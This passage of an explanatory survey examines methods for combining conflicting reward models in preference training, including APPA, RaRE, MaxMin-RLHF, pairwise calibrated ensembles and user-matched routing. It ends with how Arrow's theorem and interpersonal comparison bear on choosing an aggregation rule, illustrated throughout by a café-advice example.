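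The threshold of 0.9 is easy to reach. Scores of 0.9 from one country and 0.5 from another give an index of 0.92, so the server would treat them as fair. Before reinforcement learning, the index was already 0.98 for Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity, two of the measures used as rewards. The adaptive rule therefore probably acted as a plain mean for most of those runs. The results fit this. For example, the two rules' figures for agreement in ranking were identical to two decimal places. Where the rules differed, neither was consistently better. In one ranking task, the adaptive rule had a higher average score than the plain mean, 0.61 against 0.58, but the worst-served country did slightly better under the plain mean, 0.47 against 0.45.

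In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested the rule on three small models from different families. They added OpinionQA, an American survey in which the groups are demographic, such as Protestants or people in the South. The table gives the worst-served group's score on the ranking tasks, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Groups | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
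|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups | Gemma | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups | Llama | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups | Qwen | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA's main result, an improvement of up to 28 percent over the mean, is in the top row. With the other two models, it improved on the mean by 17 and 22 percent on the country rankings. The gains for the American groups were between 2 and 10 percent, and with two of the three models, the minimum left the worst-off group better off than APPA did. With Gemma and Qwen, the worst-off American group ended below its starting point under all three rules. When the task was to predict percentages instead of rankings, APPA improved on the mean by 2 to 4 percent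 with Gemma and Llama on both surveys, and by 15 percent with Qwen on the country data.

The 28 percent figure also depends on the baseline. Before any fine-tuning on the survey, the Gemma model scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. Fine-tuning on each question's most common answer lowered this to 0.329, and APPA raised it to 0.461, about 6 percent above the original score.

No group's members judged the policy's answers. Many countries had answered only some of the survey questions, so a small model predicted each group's opinions from a few examples, and those predictions supplied both the rewards and the final scores. The results show that a rule can balance predicted survey opinions, but they don't show whether it can balance people's reactions to advice about a café. Srewa and colleagues leave longer, less structured answers to future work.

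### Does APPA's formula favour neglected groups?

APPA keeps a running average h of each group's past scores and turns it into a multiplier:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / the sum of the same expression over all groups

A group with a low h gets a large α. The server then calculates

combined score = log( (1/N) × Σ exp(α_g × r_g) )

The derivative with respect to one group's score shows how much influence that group has on training. It is proportional to

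α_g × exp(α_g × r_g)

The α in front gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low, as intended. The exponential contains the group's score for the current answer, so it gives more weight to groups that already like that answer. These effects can conflict, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the extra weight for neglected groups is "not guaranteed for every rollout".

Suppose there are two groups, the neglected one with a historical average of 0.80 and the other with 0.90, and they score the current answer 0.2 and 0.9. The neglected group has about 2.5 times as much influence as the other, as intended. If the averages are 0.84 and 0.85 instead, the neglected group has 20 percent less influence than the other. The formula therefore fails only when the groups' historical averages are nearly equal, which is when failure matters least. With 20 groups, each α is about 0.05 and the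 exponential hardly varies, so the neglected group has more influence once the historical averages differ by more than about 0.005.

The multipliers therefore account for nearly all of APPA's effect, and it behaves much like a weighted mean. The log and exponential pull it slightly in the wrong direction, towards unequal outcomes, for the same reason that a positive α does in Park and colleagues' formula. A plain weighted mean with the same multipliers would be simpler and would always favour the group with the poorer history.

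Using APPA with ordinary reward models creates a greater difficulty. The histories are comparable in the experiments because every group's score measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary reward model's average score depends on its arbitrary zero point, so a group whose model happened to give low scores would always look neglected. A group could also exploit this. Reporting every score 0.1 too low, for example, would eventually multiply its α by about 2.7 relative to the other groups'.

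### Withholding the reward

When reward models give an answer conflicting scores, a system can exclude that answer from training instead of averaging the scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with LLM judges that rate answers from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Their method, RaRE, sets an answer aside if the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points in the medical experiments). It replaces that answer's reward with the average for the remaining answers to the same prompt, so the answer has no effect on the policy.

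RaRE also gives more weight to confident judges. It calculates a judge's score by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and calculates confidence as 1/(1 + variance). A judge split evenly between 3 and 5 has a score of 4 and a confidence of 0.5. If another judge is certain of a 2, the combined rating is 2.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.

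The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different judges and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained base model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean without disputed answers | 0.347 |
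| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

All the judges used the same criteria, but changing only the judge moved the score from 0.296 to 0.339. Averaging two judges' scores gave a worse result than using the better judge alone. Leaving out the answers the two judges disagreed on, about 5 percent of the total for Gemini and DeepSeek, gave a better result than either judge alone.

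The gain may be fragile. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 0.330 with the chosen threshold, which set aside 5 percent of answers, 0.273 with a slightly looser one that set aside 2 percent, and 0.314 with no threshold. Loosening the threshold slightly should move the score toward the no-threshold result, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. On science questions, where the researchers did train with five seeds, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

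In the café example, the two reward models' scores differ widely for both the frank reply and the gentle one, so RaRE would set both replies aside. With only the compromise left, its reward would equal the average, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If the policy also generated a reply with faulty arithmetic that both models scored low, it would learn to favor the compromise over that reply, but still nothing about frankness or tact. On contested questions, the policy therefore keeps the starting model's habits.

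Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter may discard an answer that one judge correctly flagged as unsafe and the other missed. It also can't catch biases that the judges share. The judges differ in developer and training but apply the same criteria, so a disagreement more often suggests that one is wrong. When reward models are trained on different annotator pools, a disagreement may mean that each has correctly predicted what its own annotators want.

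### Correcting the model that is wrong

If a conflict has a right answer, the developer can find out which model is wrong and correct it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents a procedure for classifiers that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, such as whether a particular person earns more than $50,000 a year or will reoffend within two years.

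The procedure takes the two models that disagree most and collects the cases where one predicts a clearly higher probability than the other. Labels that neither model has trained on show which model does worse on those cases. The procedure then shifts that model's predictions by

λ × (average label − average prediction) + (1 − λ) × (average of all models − average prediction)

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and agreement. It keeps the shift only if the model's error on those cases falls, then moves on to the next pair. Across four datasets with 25 models each, this reduced the rate of disagreement by 91 to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +2.6 percent.

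A developer could apply this to reward models by treating each one as a predictor of which answer people prefer. Suppose that, on a set of pairs with one frank and one gentle reply, the frankness-trained model gives the frank reply an 80 percent chance of winning and the tact-trained model gives it 20 percent. If 90 percent of the new labels favour frankness, the procedure corrects the tact-trained model. With λ at 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5, which raises that model's prediction to 70 percent. The two models now agree much more closely, but only because the new labels came from people who like frankness. Labels from the other pool would have changed the frankness-trained model instead. If the labels came equally from both pools, the models would move towards 50 percent, the same prediction that pooling the data would have produced.

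Haghighat and colleagues' other methods carry a similar risk. One of them flips training labels that contradict the models' average prediction by a wide margin. Such labels may well be errors in income data, but in preference data they may be the choices of a minority, which the method would change to match the majority. The methods suit questions whose labels a developer can check against a fact, such as how many grams are in an ounce.

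## Should the differences be removed or kept?

No fact determines whether a chatbot should be frank or tactful with someone who wants to open a café. A developer whose reward models differ on this has to decide whether to apply the same priorities to every user or keep both sets in use.

That decision matters only for differences that reflect what people want. Reward models also differ because of their random seeds, base models and the wording of their training answers, and nobody chose those differences. If two reward models learned from the same labels but rank the café replies in opposite orders, averaging their scores does not override anyone's preferences. A change of labelling supplier is a mixed case. The new annotators may hold different values, but if the developer picked the supplier for its price, nobody decided that those values should replace the old annotators'.

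### The case for one set of priorities

People who rely on advice need to know what kind of advice they are getting. If a chatbot has always pointed out financial risks, its user will reasonably take silence about the rent to mean the rent is fine. If the developer has since switched to the tact-trained model, that assumption could cost the user their savings.

A single set of priorities also means that similar requests get similar answers. Suppose two people paste in the same budget and ask whether they should quit their jobs. One gets a warning and stays, while the other gets encouragement and resigns. The only reason the developer could give the second person for the difference is that a different reward model was in use.

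A developer can also be held accountable for a single standard. If the developer has written down that raising serious financial risks takes priority over encouragement, it can defend that choice or change it. The standard can still allow replies to vary with a user's circumstances, such as a recent bereavement.

### The case for keeping several

Reasonable people disagree about how far an adviser should interfere, so a developer who sets one standard has to overrule some of them. Pooling everyone's labels tends to favour the larger group, and training can then increase that group's advantage. Suppose 55 percent of the pooled labels favour the frank café reply over the gentle one, and the starting policy writes each equally often. The best policy then writes the frank reply 69 percent of the time with a β of 0.25, and 98 percent of the time with a β of 0.05.

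In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to imitate a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different tastes. To measure how sharing a reward model affects the smaller group, they trained one model on both groups' labels and tested how well it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
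| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss would.

They also proved a lower bound on what a group loses when it shares a policy trained on a single reward model, compared with having a policy of its own:

loss ≥ c × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the KL penalty and the reward model's features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. In the café example, 88 percent of one pool and 12 percent of the other choose the frank reply over the gentle one, so ε is 0.76 for that pair of replies. If a pool's share falls from one half to one eleventh, ε × (1 − η) rises from 0.38 to 0.69.

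The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result for single reward models, but using several reward models doesn't avoid the problem if they all train one policy. When two groups want opposite things, no single policy can serve both as well as separate policies would.

One remedy, MaxMin, sorts annotators into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At every step, it updates the policy for whichever group has the lowest average reward. In tests on three pairs of groups, the less well-served group preferred the MaxMin policy's answers to the starting model's 54.5 to 57.5 percent of the time. With one reward model trained on a 10:1 mix, the figure was 45 or 46 percent. But MaxMin's reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is a single model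 trained on a 1:1 mix, for which the figure was 52 to 54 percent. Each test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both imitated the annotators and judged the answers.

### Matching the population pair by pair

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, from June 2025, sets a standard for representing a population with several reward functions. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that prefer one answer should match the share of annotators who do. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the frank reply to the gentle one, reward functions with 70 percent of the total weight should too. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

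average of (share of reward functions − share of annotators)² ≤ ε

over random prompts and pairs of answers. (This ε is unrelated to the one in MaxMin.) An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

The paper proves that the number of reward functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however large the population is. The reasoning is like that of an opinion poll. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and use each one's complete ranking as a reward function, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions would keep the error within an ε of 0.01. In practice, nobody knows any annotator's complete ranking. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every true share is known.

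The researchers therefore build ensembles one model at a time. They train a reward model on the observed shares, train the next one on the errors that remain, and readjust the weights. They built eight-member ensembles from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of labels | Labels per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
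| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Models' scores | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

The baseline for the ensembles was an ideal single reward model that always prefers the majority's answer. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, this model has a squared error of 0.37², or about 0.14. Ensembles of two to four members did better than the baseline on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six members. However, the baseline is weak on squared error because a single model can only represent a pair as 0 or 100 percent. The PersonalLLM result also shows only that an ensemble can imitate other models.

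An ensemble can match how annotators split on every pair of answers and still never rank some annotators' favourite answer first. In the café example, half the annotators rank the replies frank, compromise, gentle, and the other half rank them in reverse. If half the reward functions rank them compromise, frank, gentle and the other half rank them gentle, frank, compromise, every pair still splits evenly. The ensemble is then perfectly calibrated, but no reward function puts the frank reply first. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that fixing it would require annotators to rank larger sets of answers.

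Calibration also preserves labeling errors. If everyone prefers the frank reply but carelessly marks the gentle one 20 percent of the time, a calibrated ensemble gives 20 percent of its weight to reward functions that prefer the gentle reply. A policy trained on one of those functions would consistently give advice that nobody wanted. A developer should therefore use repeat labels to estimate the noise before concluding that a minority holds a different preference.

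Some reward functions in an ensemble may encode extreme views, and a developer can provably remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration. But this guarantee is of little use for divided populations, because an outlier must disagree with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible reward function does. On MultiPref, the best possible function disagrees with about 37 percent of labels, so an outlier would have to disagree with more than about 74 percent. No function can meet that threshold, since even one that always sided with the minority would disagree with only 63 percent.

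### A fair mix for the population, shifting advice for each person

One way to use a calibrated ensemble is to train a policy on each reward function and draw one at random for each request. Across many users, each view then appears about as often as annotators hold it, but for any one user the system's priorities change between requests. The researchers recommend random draws mainly for creative work, such as writing stories, where variety is welcome.

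Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, note the same difficulty with setting a target mix of perspectives for each prompt. They derive the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to such a target. The share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target counts. If ordinary training would make 88 percent of replies frank and 12 percent gentle, a half-and-half target with α at 0.5 gives 73 and 27 percent. In their experiments, they apply the target to all relevant prompts together, so the answer to any one prompt can stay the same. But a policy could meet that target by being frank about careers and gentle about relationships, a division that nobody chose.

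The table compares several arrangements for the café question when half the users share each pool's preferences and β is 0.25. The scores come from the reward model that matches each user's preferences.

| Arrangement | Average score | Opposite advice on asking twice |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy for each request | 1.06 | 39% |
| Random policy, fixed for each user | 1.06 | Almost never |
| One policy trained on the mean score | 1.39 | 2% |
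| Policy matched to the user, right 75% of the time | 1.50 | Almost never |
| Policy matched to the user, always right | 1.94 | Almost never |

Permanently assigning each user a random policy makes the advice consistent but leaves half of users with the policy they like less. Matching users to the policy they prefer beats the shared compromise only if the system is right more than 69 percent of the time. At 75 percent, the quarter of users who are mismatched average a score of 0.18, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off users would still prefer the compromise.

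Letting users choose a policy gives them a say, but someone set on opening a café may choose the gentle one because its answers don't mention the rent. The calibration research keeps its ensembles small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's existing biases.

A chatbot can also give several views in one reply, including both the frank assessment and the best reasons for going ahead. This works better for advice than for tasks where the chatbot has to act, such as sending a resignation letter. Someone also still has to decide which views to include. On very sensitive topics, the researchers consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer, though they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias.

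Disclosure is easy to add and works with any of these arrangements. The café user would know what to ask next after reading a notice that the reply puts encouragement ahead of risk warnings, but not after reading a general notice that answers may vary.

### Can a system match priorities to people?

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained several scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, using ordinary preference pairs with no record of who preferred what. A router weights the heads according to the prompt and a short statement of what the user wants. They trained the router on 50 examples of each quality, such as clarity or humour. For each example, the method multiplies every head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where τ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then trains the router towards these new weights. For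 example, if a frank head and a tactful head start with equal weights, τ is 1 and the user picks the frank reply, losses of 0.13 for the frank head and 2.13 for the tactful head give new weights of 88 and 12 percent.

On RPR, a dataset that states the criterion for each comparison, MiCRo predicted 82 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 66 percent for a single head. Most of that gain seems to come from a weak baseline, since the two methods scored 81 and 80 percent on the same test when trained on a large general dataset instead. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 78 and 76 percent. The added context also names the criterion, whereas a café user rarely says that they value frankness above encouragement. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often leave their intentions implicit.

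*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the relevant preference in a long profile. It combined 18 sets of values, taken from World Values Survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 profiles. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. Four prompted language models and two trained reward models chose between answers in 165,888 comparisons.

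With the full profile, the best model chose correctly about 75 percent of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 percent. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The gap still shows that the models often failed to find or apply relevant information in the full profile. The six models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so current ones may do better.

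When a user's values and style preferences favoured different answers, the models followed style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A café user who wants frank advice in a warm tone could therefore get a warm answer that leaves out the warning. Answers also aren't neutral when matching fails. Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular answers, although about 54 percent of the survey respondents fell into the two groups with traditional values. Ghate and colleagues add that a real system would need users' permission to keep such profiles and should let them inspect and delete the data.

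A simpler approach is to ask users what they want and put their answer in the prompt, but the policy must still be able to follow it. In an October 2026 study, Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural contrast such as individualism and collectivism. They used six contrasts and trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, for 12 runs per model.

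The models' default answers soon came mostly from the trained side. With further training, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, even on topics absent from the training data. This decline came later when they answered in their own words instead of choosing an option. They mostly failed on questions where they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view.

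Some of the damage was reversible. Llama models that had almost entirely stopped following such instructions were briefly trained to recognise which answer fitted which view. They then followed instructions for both sides on over 90 percent of new questions and mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition questions resembled the test instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

The training was deliberately one-sided, so the study doesn't show how much flexibility ordinary chatbots have lost. It does suggest that a developer who trains hard for one set of priorities may leave users unable to opt out of them. Keeping a separate policy for each reward model would avoid this, but the developer would have to train and run them all.

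### What social choice theory adds

Any arrangement that serves people with conflicting preferences through one policy needs a rule for combining those preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on such rules for cases with at least three alternatives and a finite group of two or more people who each rank them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

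- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting can fail by producing a cycle. Suppose three equally large pools rank the café replies from best to worst. The first pool ranks them frank, compromise, gentle; the second ranks them compromise, gentle, frank; and the third ranks them gentle, frank, compromise. A majority then prefers the frank reply to the compromise, the compromise to the gentle reply, and the gentle reply to the frank one.

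Majority voting produces no such cycles if every pool likes replies less the further they are from its favourite on the single scale from frank to gentle. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then wins. The third pool above doesn't meet this condition because it ranks the compromise last. Arrow's theorem may therefore matter less for a dispute about tact alone than for one that also involves caution and freedom.

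A policy can also avoid a cycle by answering at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes maximal lotteries, which set the probability of each answer so that no other mix of answers would win a majority comparison against the lottery on average. In the café cycle, each reply gets a probability of one third, so someone who asks twice gets different replies two thirds of the time. Treating the pools equally again makes the advice inconsistent for each person.

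Arrow's framework uses only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Reward models produce scores, which seem to make that comparison possible. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that richer information of this kind is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. If the scores are comparable, their mean satisfies versions of all five conditions.

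But the scores have to be comparable between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparable units from comparable levels. Taking the mean requires comparable units, so that a gain of one point counts equally for both pools. Taking the minimum, as MaxMin does with average rewards, requires comparable levels, so that one pool can be called worse off than the other. Preference labels establish neither, because each reward model has its own zero point and unit. Standardising the scores assumes a common unit, but the order of two replies can then depend on which other replies are in the group, which violates Arrow's last condition. The average scores in the table of café arrangements also assume comparable units.

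*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward model built as a linear function of fixed features can reverse even a preference that every annotator shares. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others can outweigh fitting the unanimous one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) conjectures that its own impossibility results extend to transformers of a fixed design.

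Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". Choosing an aggregation rule is also a value judgment, and preference labels can't show which rule is right. Suppose one reply is worth 2 points to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Averaging users' scores rates the two replies equally, while multiplying the scores together favours the first.

Developers make this choice even when they don't notice it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that training one reward model on conflicting judgements already aggregates them. In effect, each pool's weight is the number of labels the developer happened to buy from it. An ensemble needs weights too, so the demand that someone answer for the priorities also applies to developers who keep several reward models. They can meet that demand by publishing whose labels trained each model,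 how much weight it has and why.
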